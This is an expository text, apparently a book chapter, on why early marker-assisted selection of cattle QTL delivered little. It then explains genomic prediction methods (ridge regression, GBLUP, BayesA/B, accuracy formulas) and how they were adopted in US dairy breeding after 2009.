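Many published effects of 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations probably came from chromosome segments with no QTL. Most published effects above one standard deviation had standard errors of about 0.25, so the largest reported effects were often among the least precise.

By June 2011, a public database listed 4,682 QTL for 376 cattle traits. According to *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era*, some were duplicates and others were too poorly mapped to be of practical value. Dekkers reports that independent studies had confirmed only a limited proportion of the QTL from early livestock scans, and even fewer led to tests that breeders used.

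The winner's curse led breeders to overestimate the effects of the loci they had found, so they expected too much from these loci and selected on them too strongly at the expense of all the others. It did not reduce the variance at these loci. Re-estimating the effects in a second, independent set of animals corrects the estimates, and statistical methods that shrink uncertain effects towards zero correct much of the bias without a second set.

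### Markers that point to different alleles in different families

Most mapped QTL had linkage equilibrium markers, whose alleles accompany the better QTL allele in some families and the worse one in others. Researchers therefore had to estimate a marker's effect separately in each family. With 20 families of 50 offspring, each estimate uses 50 animals instead of the 1,000 that researchers could pool if the same marker allele always accompanied the better QTL allele. Its standard error is √20, or about 4.5, times as large. In many families the bull is not Qq, so there is no effect to estimate. Hayes and Goddard estimated that the average locus is Qq in no more than about one bull in five, although the loci that scans detect are probably Qq more often.

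Recombination also weakens the link between a marker and a QTL within a family. If it separates them in one transmission out of ten, an animal that has inherited a bull's marker allele through two transmissions has an 81% chance of also carrying the QTL allele linked to it in the bull. After five transmissions, the chance is 59%. This was the smaller of the two problems, since markers in Meuwissen and Goddard's simulations still helped considerably even when they often failed to trace the QTL.

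Dense markers solved most of this problem within a breed. The chip that French breeders adopted in 2008 had about 20 markers per centimorgan, so every QTL had several markers close enough for their association with it to last many generations. Differences between breeds remain a problem. Mussayeva and Samarina (2026), in *Resolving Cattle GWAS Loci*, point out that the allele a marker predicts can change from one breed to another, so a marker that works well in one population may work badly in the next even when the gene affects the trait in both. For example, associations carry over only partly between Holstein-Friesian, Jersey and Angus cattle.

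Bouwman and colleagues tested their 163 variants in 30,175 more cattle from 10 populations. They confirmed 86 in at least one population but only 28 in more than one, compared with 11 expected by chance. Changing associations are one possible reason for the failures. Some variants were also absent from some breeds, some test populations may have been too small, and some original findings may have been false.

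Linkage equilibrium markers had a serious problem in that marker and QTL alleles were paired differently in different families, which is why the French programme devoted about half of its genotyping to relatives. But this cannot explain why a few loci captured so little of the variation, because a direct test for *PLAG1* would avoid the problem and still explain almost none of the variation in height.

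### Large effects that breeders had already used, or did not want

A locus contributes 2p(1 − p)a² to the genetic variance, where p is the frequency of one allele and a is its effect. When the favourable allele reaches 99%, the variance is 4% of what it is at 50%. Breeders who select on records make alleles with large favourable effects more common, and so remove most of the variance at those loci without knowing that the genes exist. *The Evolution and Role of Molecular Tools in Measuring Diversity* likewise concludes that the favourable versions of major genes have probably become universal in any population with many generations of effective selection.

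The *PLAG1* allele that makes cattle taller is almost fixed in Holsteins, Limousins and Charolais, which are all tall breeds. The rarer allele has a frequency of 7% in Angus and 16% in Herefords. If both alleles were equally common and the effect stayed the same, the locus would explain about 0.5% of the variance in Angus and 0.4% in Herefords. Uneven allele frequencies therefore reduce the variance that *PLAG1* explains, but it would explain little even without them.

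Nearly half of the 163 height variants lie in parts of the genome that show signs of past selection, about 30 times the rate for other variants. The direction of selection has changed over time, which may have kept some of these sites variable. Early farmers bred cattle smaller than their wild ancestors, and recent breeders have made several dairy and dual-purpose breeds taller again.

When an allele with a large effect is still at an intermediate frequency after decades of selection, a breeder should suspect a drawback like that of *DGAT1*. Watson and colleagues found another trade-off in Holsteins, at the locus for hornlessness. Breeders may want to select for hornless cattle, but one version of the chromosome segment carrying the hornless allele, the Friesian haplotype, also has undesirable effects on udder shape.

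Despite the drawbacks, dog breeders have deliberately kept mutations with extreme effects, such as the one that gives dachshunds their short legs, while cattle breeders have removed similar mutations because of their side effects. Bouwman and colleagues found that 17 loci known from comparisons of dog breeds explained 13.5% of the variation in body size among village dogs. In cattle, 163 variants explained about the same share in the breed where they explained the most.

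These losses were decisive for particular genes, such as *ABCG2*, but mattered less for a trait as a whole because cattle still had plenty of genetic variance, and breeders continued to make progress from it.

### What genotyping cost

Microsatellite tests were expensive enough to determine a programme's design. The French programme used about three markers per region, so following 200 regions would have required 600 markers for every animal, including the relatives. This expense made the spread of effects across many loci a bigger problem, because breeders could not afford to track many more of them.

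The small size of mapping studies was an equally serious limit. Most early scans could detect only effects of about 0.35 standard deviations or more. Hayes and Goddard calculated that loci with effects that large would explain 58% of the variance in dairy cattle and 20% in pigs, even if researchers found every one and measured its effect without error. To find enough loci to explain 90%, a scan would have to detect effects as small as 0.1 standard deviations. They cite a design with a power of 0.73 to detect such effects, which uses 20 bulls with 200 sons each and 100 daughters with records per son.

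That would mean milk records from 400,000 cows and 4,000 progeny-tested sons, compared with 1,518 sons in the 1995 Holstein scan. The Canadian scheme that Schaeffer described tested 500 bulls a year, so it would have needed eight years to test that many. Cheaper DNA tests would not have produced the bulls any faster. The shortage of informative animals eased only when farmers began to genotype large numbers of cows that had their own milk records.

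### Were markers and data simply too scarce?

Marker-assisted selection was arguably sound in principle but came too early, when researchers had too few markers and animals to find enough loci or measure them well. The improvement in the French predictions is good evidence for this view, and so are the QTL counts from different cattle breeds. Watson and colleagues found 50 and 41 QTL in Holsteins and Brown Swiss, with over 20,000 cows each, but only 13 and 14 in two breeds with a few thousand. They attribute the difference mainly to sample size.

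Whether more data would have been enough depends on the number of loci. In an idealised example, the genome consists of 1,000 independent segments and the trait has a heritability of 0.5. Researchers estimate the effect of every segment, and breeders then score each animal by adding up either only the estimates more than three standard errors from zero, as in marker-assisted selection, or all 1,000, including those for segments with no effect on the trait. The table gives the approximate accuracy of each score.

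| Segments with a real effect, all equal | 800 animals, significant only | 800 animals, all segments | 3,200 animals, significant only | 3,200 animals, all segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.78 |

With five loci, selecting the significant ones works very well even with 800 animals. With 100 loci, the method fails with 800 animals but succeeds with 3,200, so the argument from scarcity is correct in this case. With 1,000 loci, it fails at both sample sizes, although the same data could support a far better prediction. The effects of loci below the significance threshold are poorly estimated individually, but these loci account for nearly all of the genetic variance, which breeders lose by discarding them.

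Real cattle look most like the bottom row. In *Integrating pangenome and imputation framework reveals structural variants affecting stature*, Naji, Sorin and colleagues (2026) studied 11,902 French Holstein bulls, nearly eight times as many as in the 1995 scan. They tested more than 14 million small variants and about 38,000 larger insertions and deletions, which ordinary marker chips mostly miss. They found two clear regions for height, five for fat content and none for protein yield. A shortage of markers cannot explain that result. *Genome-wide association study and fine-mapping using imputed sequences to prioritize candidate genes* (2025) reports 381 peaks for 30 traits, about 13 per trait, from as many as 50,309 Holstein bulls.

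Even larger samples reveal many more associations. In *A million-cow genome-wide association study of productive life in U.S. Holstein cows*, Liang, Prakapenka and colleagues (2024) studied how long 1,103,641 cows stayed in the milking herd. Of 75,282 markers, 5,390 had significant effects, spread over all 29 autosomes. The number of separate loci is much smaller, because neighbouring markers often reflect the same gene. Of the 300 strongest effects, 95 were in one stretch of chromosome 10.

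The number of animals needed to detect a locus rises steeply as its effect gets smaller. For an even chance of detection at the threshold Bouwman and colleagues used, a study needs a sample size of about 30 divided by the share of phenotypic variance that the locus explains. For a trait with a heritability of 0.28 and 1,000 equal loci, that is a little over 100,000 animals. With 10,000 loci, it is about 1.1 million. US Holstein breeders now have data on this scale. *Large-Sample Genomic Data Mining for Quantitative Traits in U.S. Holstein Cows* reports more than 7.1 million genotyped animals by March 2024, and more than 1.6 million genotyped cows with records by the end of 2023. With this many animals, researchers could eventually find most of the loci that matter, but using them all would mean selecting on many loci rather than a few.

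More data would therefore have addressed some of the causes. A larger sample reduces the winner's curse at any given locus. In the earlier example, four times as many animals would have raised the chance of detection from 16% to 84% and lowered the average significant estimate from 0.18 to 0.11, close to the true 0.10. The curse would then affect smaller loci that the study could only just detect. Dense, cheap markers also removed most of the problems caused by family-specific arrangements within a breed, along with the cost of following many regions.

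More data could not make the effects larger, restore variance at a locus where every animal already has the good allele, or separate a gene's benefit from its side effects. It would not always identify the gene either, because animals of one breed inherit chromosomes in long blocks. Mussayeva and Samarina distinguish identifying the gene from prediction, since a breeder can use a marker without knowing which nearby variant is the cause, as long as the association between them lasts.

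## Predicting from all markers at once

In 2001 Meuwissen and colleagues proposed estimating an effect for every segment of the genome and adding up all the estimates, however small, to predict an animal's breeding value. Breeders would no longer have to choose loci. Mike Goddard, one of the three authors, later told the genetics website Genes to Genomes that most researchers at the time wanted to map individual QTL first and then select on them. Nobody could yet genotype livestock at the density the method required, so the three tested it on a simulated population.

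Parts of the idea were already in print. Lande and Thompson (1990) had regressed a trait on many markers together. Daetwyler (2009), in *Genome-Wide Evaluation of Populations*, mentions two more forerunners. Nejati-Javaremi and colleagues (1997) measured how alike two animals are by comparing their alleles at every locus, whereas ordinary BLUP uses the pedigree. Whittaker and colleagues (2000) worked on ridge regression, which became the simplest form of the new method. Haley and Visscher had introduced the term "genomic selection" at a conference in 1998.

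### More effects than animals

The method starts from one equation for each animal with a record:

y = μ + Σ xⱼgⱼ + e

Here y is the record, μ is the population average, gⱼ is the effect of one copy of a chosen allele at marker j, and e is everything the markers do not explain. The genotype xⱼ is −1, 0 or 1 for an animal with zero, one or two copies of that allele. Once researchers have estimated the effects, they can predict a newborn calf's breeding value from its DNA alone by adding xⱼgⱼ over all the markers. The markers must be dense enough for every QTL to be in linkage disequilibrium with at least one of them.

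The usual way to estimate such effects is least squares, which picks the values that make the predicted records as close as possible to the real ones. It gives a single answer only if there are at least as many animals as effects. The table shows a simplified example with three cows, four markers and a calf. The records are deviations from a known average.

| Animal | Marker 1 | Marker 2 | Marker 3 | Marker 4 | Milk record |
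|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +400 kg |
| Cow B | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | +240 kg |
| Cow C | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −240 kg |
| Calf | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | none |

Marker effects of −160, +160, +400 and 0 kg reproduce all three records exactly. So do effects of +320, 0, +80 and +160 kg, and infinitely many other sets. Least squares gives no basis for choosing between these two sets, although the calf's predicted breeding value is −160 kg with one and +480 kg with the other. Real studies would have the same problem on a much larger scale. In *Genomic Selection*, Meuwissen gives the example of estimating the effects of 60,000 alleles from 1,000 to 2,000 animals.

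Marker-assisted selection avoided the problem by discarding effects that were not significant, but this left most of the variance in a polygenic trait unexplained.

### Shrinking every effect towards zero

The simplest of the 2001 methods treats marker effects the way BLUP treats breeding values, as random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. The analyst looks for the effects that make this total as small as possible:

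sum of squared errors + λ × sum of squared effects

Large effects now add to the total, so a marker gets one only if it improves the fit by enough to make up for it. This is ridge regression, and its solution is

ĝ = (X′X + λI)⁻¹ X′(y − μ)

where X is the table of genotypes, with a row for each animal and a column for each marker, X′ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, and I is a matrix with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. When markers outnumber animals, X′X has no inverse, which is why least squares fails. Adding λ to the diagonal guarantees an inverse, and therefore a single answer.

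The right value of λ is the variance of e divided by the variance of the marker effects. Suppose milk yield in the toy case has a heritability of 0.4, the phenotypic variance is 1, and both alleles are equally common in the population at every marker. Each marker contributes half the variance of its effect to the genetic variance. For four markers to contribute 0.4 in total, the effects must have a variance of 0.2. The variance of e is the remaining 0.6, so λ is 0.6 / 0.2, or 3.

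With λ = 3, the estimated effects are +80, +20, +120 and +20 kg, and the calf's predicted breeding value is 80 + 20 = +100 kg. Markers 1 and 3 have the largest estimated effects because the two good cows have two copies of the chosen allele at both. Marker 3 has a larger estimated effect than marker 1 because the poor cow has no copies at marker 3.

Shrinkage is stronger with more markers because the same genetic variance is divided among more effects. With 50,000 markers and the same heritability and allele frequencies, λ is 37,500. At this λ, fitting just one of those markers to 2,000 animals would shrink its estimated effect to less than 3% of the least-squares estimate. The markers' combined effect can still be large, since many neighbouring markers may track the same QTL and each gets a small part of its effect.

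### The same predictions from relationships

Ridge regression gives exactly the same predictions as ordinary BLUP if the analyst replaces the pedigree relationships with relationships calculated from the markers. In 2008 VanRaden, in *Efficient Methods to Compute Genomic Predictions*, set out the formula that many breeders now use for this genomic relationship matrix:

G = ZZ′ / [2 Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

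Z is the table of genotypes after subtracting the population average for each marker, and pⱼ is the frequency of the chosen allele at marker j. The formula multiplies two animals' values in Z at each marker, adds the products and rescales the total. Sharing a rare allele counts for more than sharing a common one.

In the toy case, the population averages are zero and the divisor is 2. Cows A and B have a relationship of (1 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 2 = 1, and neither is related to C. The calf has a relationship of 0.5 with A, 0 with B and −0.5 with C. A negative value means that two animals are less alike than an average pair in the original population. Each cow's relationship with itself is 1.5, compared with about 1 for a cow that is not inbred. It is higher because each cow is homozygous at three of the four markers, and two would be expected by chance.

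The BLUP equation is then

â = G(G + kI)⁻¹(y − μ)

where â is the list of estimated breeding values and k is the variance of e divided by the genetic variance, here 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The part after the first G works out at 120, 40 and −80 kg for cows A, B and C. Multiplying these by the calf's relationships gives 0.5 × 120 + 0 × 40 + (−0.5) × (−80) = +100 kg, the same as from the marker effects. The cows' estimates are +220, +180 and −120 kg. If A and B were unrelated, their own records would give +200 and +120 kg, so each gains from the other's good record.

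Breeders call this version genomic BLUP, or GBLUP. Its practical advantage is that it needs a matrix with one row per animal, not one per marker. VanRaden tried both versions on simulated genotypes for 2,967 real Holstein bulls, with 50,000 markers. Estimating the marker effects took 16 hours for each trait. Building G took nine hours and inverting it took about 12 minutes. Traits with similar reliability could then share the inverted matrix, with almost no extra computation. The two sets of predictions had a correlation of 0.997, and they agreed perfectly in smaller data sets, where the marker-effect calculation could run for longer.

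Genomic relationships are more informative than a pedigree because relatives can share more or less DNA than the pedigree predicts. Full siblings share half on average, but VanRaden puts the standard deviation at about 5 percentage points, so some pairs share 40% and others 60%. A calf that shares more segments with its high-yielding relatives gets a higher estimate than a brother that shares fewer. GBLUP can therefore estimate part of the Mendelian sampling term at birth without a list of QTL.

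In VanRaden's simulation, genomic predictions for young Holstein bulls had a reliability of 0.63, compared with 0.32 for the parent average. This gain was equivalent to having records from about 20 daughters. Reliability rose less for Jerseys, from 0.16 to 0.35, with only 563 older bulls available to estimate the marker effects.

### BayesA and BayesB

GBLUP assumes that all marker effects come from the same normal distribution. This assumption fits milk fat content poorly, because *DGAT1* explains much of the variance. GBLUP shrinks the effects of markers near *DGAT1* too much and the effects of markers in regions without a QTL too little. Meuwissen and colleagues therefore also proposed two Bayesian methods, BayesA and BayesB, that allow the variance of marker effects to differ along the genome.

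| Method | Assumed variance of a marker's effect |
|---|---|
| Ridge regression or GBLUP | The same for every marker |
| BayesA | Different for every marker, mostly small but occasionally large |
| BayesB | Zero for a certain share of markers, and as in BayesA for the rest |

BayesA and BayesB draw the variances from an inverse chi-squared distribution, which gives the marker effects a distribution with fatter tails than the normal curve. This makes large effects more probable, so they shrink less. In BayesB, the analyst must also supply the share of markers with no effect, or a way to estimate it. Neither method can be solved with a simple formula. Daetwyler's version of BayesB estimated the effects by repeated random sampling, with up to 105,000 rounds per analysis. Meuwissen, Solberg and colleagues (2009), in *A fast algorithm for BayesB type of prediction of genome-wide estimates*, replaced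 the sampling with direct calculation, which reduced accuracy by only 0.011.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 independent segments affect a trait with a heritability of 0.5, and that 800 animals have records. For this simplified example, the table shows how much of a segment's least-squares estimate each method keeps. The BayesB column assumes that the analyst knows that 95% of segments have no effect and, for simplicity, that the other effects follow a normal distribution.

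| Size of the estimate | Significance threshold of 3 standard errors | GBLUP | BayesB, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard error | 0% | 29% | 2% |
| 2 standard errors | 0% | 29% | 8% |
| 3 standard errors | 100% | 29% | 43% |
| 4 standard errors | 100% | 29% | 85% |

BayesB works like a gradual significance test. It shrinks a segment's estimated effect nearly to zero when the evidence is weak and leaves it nearly unchanged when the evidence is strong. A segment that would narrowly fail the test still contributes to the prediction. If only a few segments affect the trait, this is clearly better than shrinking every estimate by the same proportion.

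### The 2001 simulation

The simulated genome was 1,000 centimorgans (cM) long and had 1,010 markers, about one per cM. The population had an effective size of 100, meaning that it lost genetic variation as fast as an idealised, randomly mating population of 100 animals. In a population this small, many animals inherit the same stretch of chromosome from the same ancestor. Meuwissen and colleagues could therefore use the haplotype around each 1 cM segment, meaning its combination of marker alleles, to predict which QTL alleles the segment carried. Each of the 1,000 segments had about 50 haplotypes, so there were about 50,000 effects to estimate.

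The records came from 200 parents and their 2,000 offspring, all genotyped. The researchers used these 2,200 animals to estimate the effects, then predicted breeding values for 2,000 animals in the next generation from genotypes alone. The table shows how accurate each method was.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Least squares, significant segments only | 0.32 |
| BLUP, all segments | 0.73 |
| Best Bayesian method, all segments | 0.85 |

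At a heritability of 0.28, a bull would need about 15 daughters with records to reach an accuracy of 0.73 and about 35 to reach 0.85, while the simulated animals reached these accuracies at birth.

All three methods used the same animals, records and markers, so only the way of estimating the effects can explain the differences. But BLUP differed from least squares in two ways, because it kept the segments that least squares discarded and also shrank the estimates. Meuwissen attributes the low accuracy of least squares to both the lost variance and overestimated effects. The lost variance was probably the main cause, because accuracy is a correlation, and overestimating all the effects by the same proportion would not change it.

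The accuracy of 0.32 makes marker-assisted selection look worse than it was in practice. The simulated least-squares predictions used only the significant loci, whereas breeders such as those in the French programme combined marked loci with BLUP estimates for all other genes.

The result for BLUP might also have been worse in animals less closely related to those with records. The 2,000 candidates were the offspring of recorded animals, so their markers partly served as a more precise pedigree. Habier and colleagues, cited by Daetwyler, found in 2007 that accuracy falls as candidates become less related to the recorded animals. With 50 QTL, accuracy fell faster for GBLUP than for BayesB, which relies more on markers close to the QTL.

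Meuwissen and colleagues expected the predictions to bring the greatest benefit when combined with a shorter generation interval. Georges and Massey had suggested in 1991 that breeders could collect egg cells from calves still in the womb, fertilise them in the laboratory and select among the embryos by their markers, which would cut the interval in cattle to between three and six months. Breeders could not do this with a few known QTL because they still needed to wait for records to select on all the other genes, but they would not need to wait if markers captured nearly all the genetic variance.

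The method had little immediate effect on breeding. "The paper really sat in the cupboard until the technological advance came along", Hayes told Genes to Genomes. That advance was the SNP chip, which reads thousands of single-letter differences in DNA at once. The first cattle chip had about 10,000 markers.

### How the simulated genetics favoured BayesB

The gap between BLUP and the best Bayesian method, 0.73 against 0.85, depends on the kind of trait simulated. According to Daetwyler, the 2001 study and others that compared the methods over the next eight years all simulated 50 QTL or fewer. With 50 QTL in a genome of 1,000 segments, at least 95% of segments have no effect, which is close to what BayesB assumes and far from what BLUP assumes. Meuwissen and colleagues reported that their Bayesian methods did well even when the assumed distribution was wrong, but they did not test a trait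 with thousands of QTL.

Daetwyler made the missing comparison, using traits with up to several thousand QTL. The table gives the accuracies for an effective population size of 1,000, a genome of 1,000 cM, a heritability of 0.3 and 1,000 animals with records. BayesB was given the true number of QTL, which was an advantage.

| Number of QTL | GBLUP | BayesB |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| 101 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
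| 303 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 606 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 1,010 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 2,020 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

GBLUP was equally accurate whatever the number of QTL. BayesB was far more accurate than GBLUP with 51 QTL, but lost its advantage somewhere between 606 and 1,010 and was then slightly less accurate. Daetwyler attributes this to errors in estimating which markers matter, a step that BayesB adds. When most of the genome matters, there is little to gain from that step. If the analyst wrongly set the number of QTL in BayesB to 51, its accuracy fell further as the true number rose.

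In two other simulations, BayesB's lead over GBLUP also shrank as the number of QTL increased, but GBLUP caught up in only one of them. In *Different models of genetic variation and their effect on genomic evaluation*, BayesB had an accuracy of 0.82 with 100 QTL, compared with 0.56 for GBLUP. With 10,000 QTL, the accuracies were 0.57 and 0.58. In *A Fast EM Algorithm for BayesA-Like Prediction of Genomic Breeding Values*, BayesB remained about 0.01 to 0.03 ahead of GBLUP even in the scenarios with the most QTL. BayesA's accuracy was between those of GBLUP and BayesB in all eight scenarios.

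*Accuracy of genomic BLUP when considering a genomic relationship matrix* cites a finding that the advantage of BayesB fades in large data sets, because there are enough records to estimate most segments well without assuming that many of them have no effect. In dairy cattle, the two methods were nearly equally accurate for most traits.

For a highly polygenic trait, keeping all the markers therefore matters much more than choosing between GBLUP and BayesB. Even in the 2001 simulation, where the trait suited BayesB, keeping all the segments and shrinking their effects equally raised accuracy by 0.41, while allowing the shrinkage to vary added only 0.12.

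### Predicting accuracy from the number of records

A breeder considering genomic prediction needs to know how many animals to genotype. Daetwyler, Villanueva and Woolliams (2008) derived a simple formula in *Accuracy of Predicting the Genetic Risk of Disease Using a Genome-Wide Approach*. They focused mainly on human disease, but the same reasoning applies to milk yield.

Suppose that M independent segments contribute equally to a trait with a phenotypic variance of 1. Each segment accounts for h²/M of the variance. If N individuals have records, the sampling error in a segment's estimated contribution has a variance of about 1/N. The reliability of the estimate is its true variance divided by the sum of the true variance and the error variance:

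reliability = (h²/M) / (h²/M + 1/N) = Nh² / (Nh² + M)

Every segment has the same reliability, so their sum has it too, even if the segments contribute unequally. The accuracy is the square root of this reliability. With a heritability of 0.5 and as many records as loci, the formula predicts an accuracy of 0.577. Daetwyler and colleagues simulated four combinations of effect sizes and allele frequencies and got accuracies between 0.576 and 0.579.

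The formula goes wrong if the analyst sets M to the number of markers. With 1,000 loci, 10,000 records and a heritability of 0.1, the predicted accuracy is 0.71. If those loci are hidden among 100,000 independent markers, it falls to 0.10. But markers on a chromosome are not independent. Cattle of one breed inherit long blocks of DNA from a limited number of ancestors, so 50,000 markers provide far fewer than 50,000 separate pieces of information. Goddard (2008) therefore proposed using Mₑ, the effective number of segments, which is the number of independent segments that would make prediction as difficult as it is in the real genome. The formula becomes

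r = √[Nh² / (Nh² + Mₑ)]

With 3,500 progeny-tested bulls, each bull's record is the average of his daughters' records, so h² here is the reliability of that average. If that reliability is 0.8, which requires about 53 daughters per bull at a heritability of 0.28, Nh² is 2,800. With an Mₑ of 2,000, the accuracy is then √(2,800 / 4,800), or about 0.76. This corresponds to a reliability of 0.58, above the upper limit of 0.5 for a parent average. Using cows' own records, at a heritability of 0.28, the same accuracy would require 10,000 cows.

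The difficulty is knowing Mₑ. It is larger in populations with a larger effective size, Nₑ, and in species with a longer genome, L, measured in units of 100 cM. *Predictive performance of genomic selection methods for carcass traits in Hanwoo beef* gives two approximations:

Mₑ = 2NₑL / ln(4NₑL)  or  Mₑ = 2NₑL

For a breed with an effective size of 100 and a genome of 3,000 cM, these give about 640 and 6,000. The table shows how much the predicted accuracy depends on which value is right.

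| Bulls with a daughter average of reliability 0.8 | Mₑ = 640 | Mₑ = 2,000 | Mₑ = 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 3,500 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| 7,000 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.69 |

Simulations have not settled the question. In Daetwyler's population with an effective size of 1,000, the approximation with the logarithm gives 1,890 segments, but the observed accuracy of GBLUP implied only about 900. BayesB lost its advantage at close to that number of QTL, so Daetwyler recommends BayesB for traits with fewer QTL than Mₑ and GBLUP for traits with more. In *Accuracy of breeding values of 'unrelated' individuals predicted by dense SNP genotyping*, theory instead underestimated the number of segments, predicting 189 when the accuracy of GBLUP implied 516, possibly because the researchers had deliberately excluded close relatives of the animals with records.

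Close relatives share longer blocks of DNA, so a breed's Mₑ can be smaller when breeders predict the sons of recorded bulls than when they predict more distant animals. Predictions for another breed are harder still. In the Hanwoo, a Korean beef breed, the observed accuracies for four carcass traits fell between the values the two approximations predicted.

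## What genomic prediction changed in dairy cattle after 2009

The 2001 proposal needed dense markers that laboratories could read cheaply, and thousands of animals with both DNA samples and accurate records. North American dairy researchers had all of this by 2008, and the United States released its first official genomic evaluations in January 2009.

### The chip and the stored semen

By 2006 an international consortium had sequenced the cattle genome, which made it easier to find SNPs and place them on the chromosomes. Illumina's BovineSNP50 chip, which reads 54,001 SNPs at once, followed in 2007–2008. Its designers chose evenly spaced markers that varied in many breeds. In *Reliability of genomic predictions for North American Holstein bulls*, VanRaden, Van Tassell and colleagues (2009) could read 51,386 of the chip's SNPs reliably. They dropped markers with a very rare allele in Holsteins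 and about 2,000 that duplicated a neighbour, which left 38,416.

Researchers genotyped bulls using stored semen. Artificial insemination companies routinely sent samples from young bulls entering progeny tests to the Cooperative Dairy DNA Repository, which the US Department of Agriculture maintained in Maryland. By the time the chip was available, many of those bulls had large numbers of daughters in milk. The first 5,335 Holstein bulls genotyped had an average of 1,949 daughters each, or more than ten million in all.

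Nobody could have afforded to produce those records just to try out a new method. *New Technique to Tap Bulls for Breeding* (Suszkiw, 2006) reports that US companies were testing 1,200 Holstein bulls a year for about $30 million, or about $25,000 a bull. At that rate, progeny tests for 5,335 bulls would have cost over $130 million. The companies had already paid for these tests, as with the granddaughter design.

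### Schaeffer's case against the progeny test

In the 2006 paper that gave the Canadian progeny-testing costs cited earlier, Schaeffer mainly argued for replacing progeny testing. Schaeffer assumed that genotyping an animal with the 10,000-marker chip of the time would cost 500 Canadian dollars. A company would genotype 1,000 elite cows for 500,000 dollars and 500 of their bull calves for 250,000, then buy the best 20 calves for about 100,000. The total of 850,000 dollars is 3.4% of the 25 million the company would have spent testing 500 bulls. The published version of the paper puts the saving at 92%.

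Schaeffer assumed that genomic prediction would have an accuracy of 0.75 at birth, lower than the 0.85 in the 2001 simulation. In the manuscript's calculation, switching to genomic prediction slightly reduces the gain per generation but almost quadruples the gain per year. Accuracy falls from 0.99 to 0.75 for sires of bulls and rises from 0.60 to 0.75 for dams of bulls, and the sum of selection intensity times accuracy (i × r) over the four kinds of parent falls from 4.68 to 4.55. The sum of the generation intervals falls much further, from 24 years to 6, so the yearly gain rises from 0.195 to 0.758 genetic standard deviations.

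The manuscript assumed a generation interval of one year for three of the four kinds of parent, but cattle cannot reproduce that fast. A bull that starts breeding at 12 months is 21 months old when his first calves are born. Pryce and Daetwyler (2011), in *Designing dairy cattle breeding schemes under genomic selection*, report that the published paper used 1.75 years (21 months) for bulls and found that progress would be 2.17 times as fast. VanRaden (2008) was more cautious still, forecasting progress of 0.37 genetic standard deviations a year instead of 0.23.

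The simplified dairy scheme that gained 154 kg of milk a year shows the same trade. If breeders use young bulls and cows, so that the accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and the interval from 7 years to 2.5, the gain is

2.0 × 0.7 × 600 / 2.5 = 336 kg a year

The gain per generation falls from 1,080 kg to 840 kg, but generations pass nearly three times as fast. A real scheme would gain less than this because its four parental pathways do not all speed up equally. For example, farmers need most of their heifers as replacements, so they hardly select the dams of cows, and the generation interval on that pathway changes little.

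### Predicting bulls whose daughters were already in milk

Schaeffer's calculation depended on an accuracy that nobody had yet achieved in real cattle. To test whether it was achievable, VanRaden and colleagues estimated marker effects from 3,576 bulls born before 1999, using only the evaluations available in August 2003. They then predicted 1,759 bulls born from 1999 to 2002 and compared the predictions with the performance of those bulls' daughters by 2008. Splitting the bulls at random instead of by birth date would have made the test easier, because some of the predicted bulls would have had sons in the reference population, providing information that breeders don't have when choosing among calves.

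The final prediction for each bull combined the marker estimate with his parent average. The researchers adjusted for chance variation in the daughters' records when they converted the results to reliabilities. In the table, net merit is an American index of a cow's expected lifetime profit, and productive life is the time she stays in the milking herd.

| Trait | Reliability of parent average | Reliability with markers | Gain |
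|---|---|---|---|
| Net merit | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Milk yield | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Fat yield | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Protein yield | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| Fat content | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Productive life | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Daughter pregnancy rate | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Calving ease (of the bull's own calves) | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Average of all 27 traits | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

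A reliability of 0.50 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.71, close to what Schaeffer had assumed. The markers provided as much information as 11 extra daughters per bull and improved predictions for every trait. They added 0.23 to reliability for milk yield, whereas the French marker programme had shown a benefit of about 0.05 in simulations. The gain was largest for fat content because of *DGAT1*. For most other traits, VanRaden and colleagues found that marker effects were spread evenly across all the chromosomes, with only a few regions standing out.

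The average reliability was still below the 0.63 that theory predicted, perhaps partly because the real QTL lie between the markers.

Researchers could soon check predictions that breeders had used. Weigel, de los Campos and colleagues, in *Genomic Selection and its Effects on Dairy Cattle Breeding Programs*, followed 238 Holstein bulls that had only genomic evaluations in January 2009 and at least 50 milking daughters by August. For milk yield, the correlation with the daughters' performance was 0.62 for the genomic evaluation and 0.44 for the parent average. For daughter pregnancy rate, with only 60 bulls, the correlations were 0.34 and 0.21.

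### A few hundred markers against all of them

In 2009, Weigel's group also made the most direct comparison of few markers with many in real cattle. They estimated the effects of 32,518 markers on net merit in 3,305 bulls born before 1999. They then kept the 300 to 2,000 markers with the largest estimated effects, re-estimated the effects using only those, and predicted the net merit of 1,398 younger bulls. They did the same with evenly spaced markers, chosen without regard to their effects. The table gives the correlation between each prediction and the bull's later progeny test.

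| Number of markers | Largest estimated effects | Evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.428 | 0.253 |
| 500 | 0.485 | 0.333 |
| 1,000 | 0.537 | 0.422 |
| 2,000 | 0.567 | 0.539 |
| All 32,518 | 0.612 | 0.612 |

Choosing markers by their effects clearly helped, though no subset matched the full set. Although the best 300 were fewer than 1% of the markers, they explained about half as much of the variation in progeny tests as the full set, based on squared correlations. The best 2,000 explained 86% as much.

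The comparison gave selected markers an advantage, because marker-assisted selection had followed a dozen or so regions, not 300, and had chosen them from much smaller studies. But net merit combines many traits, so it probably depends on more genes than any one of them does. A small set of markers would predict fat content better than it would predict net merit.

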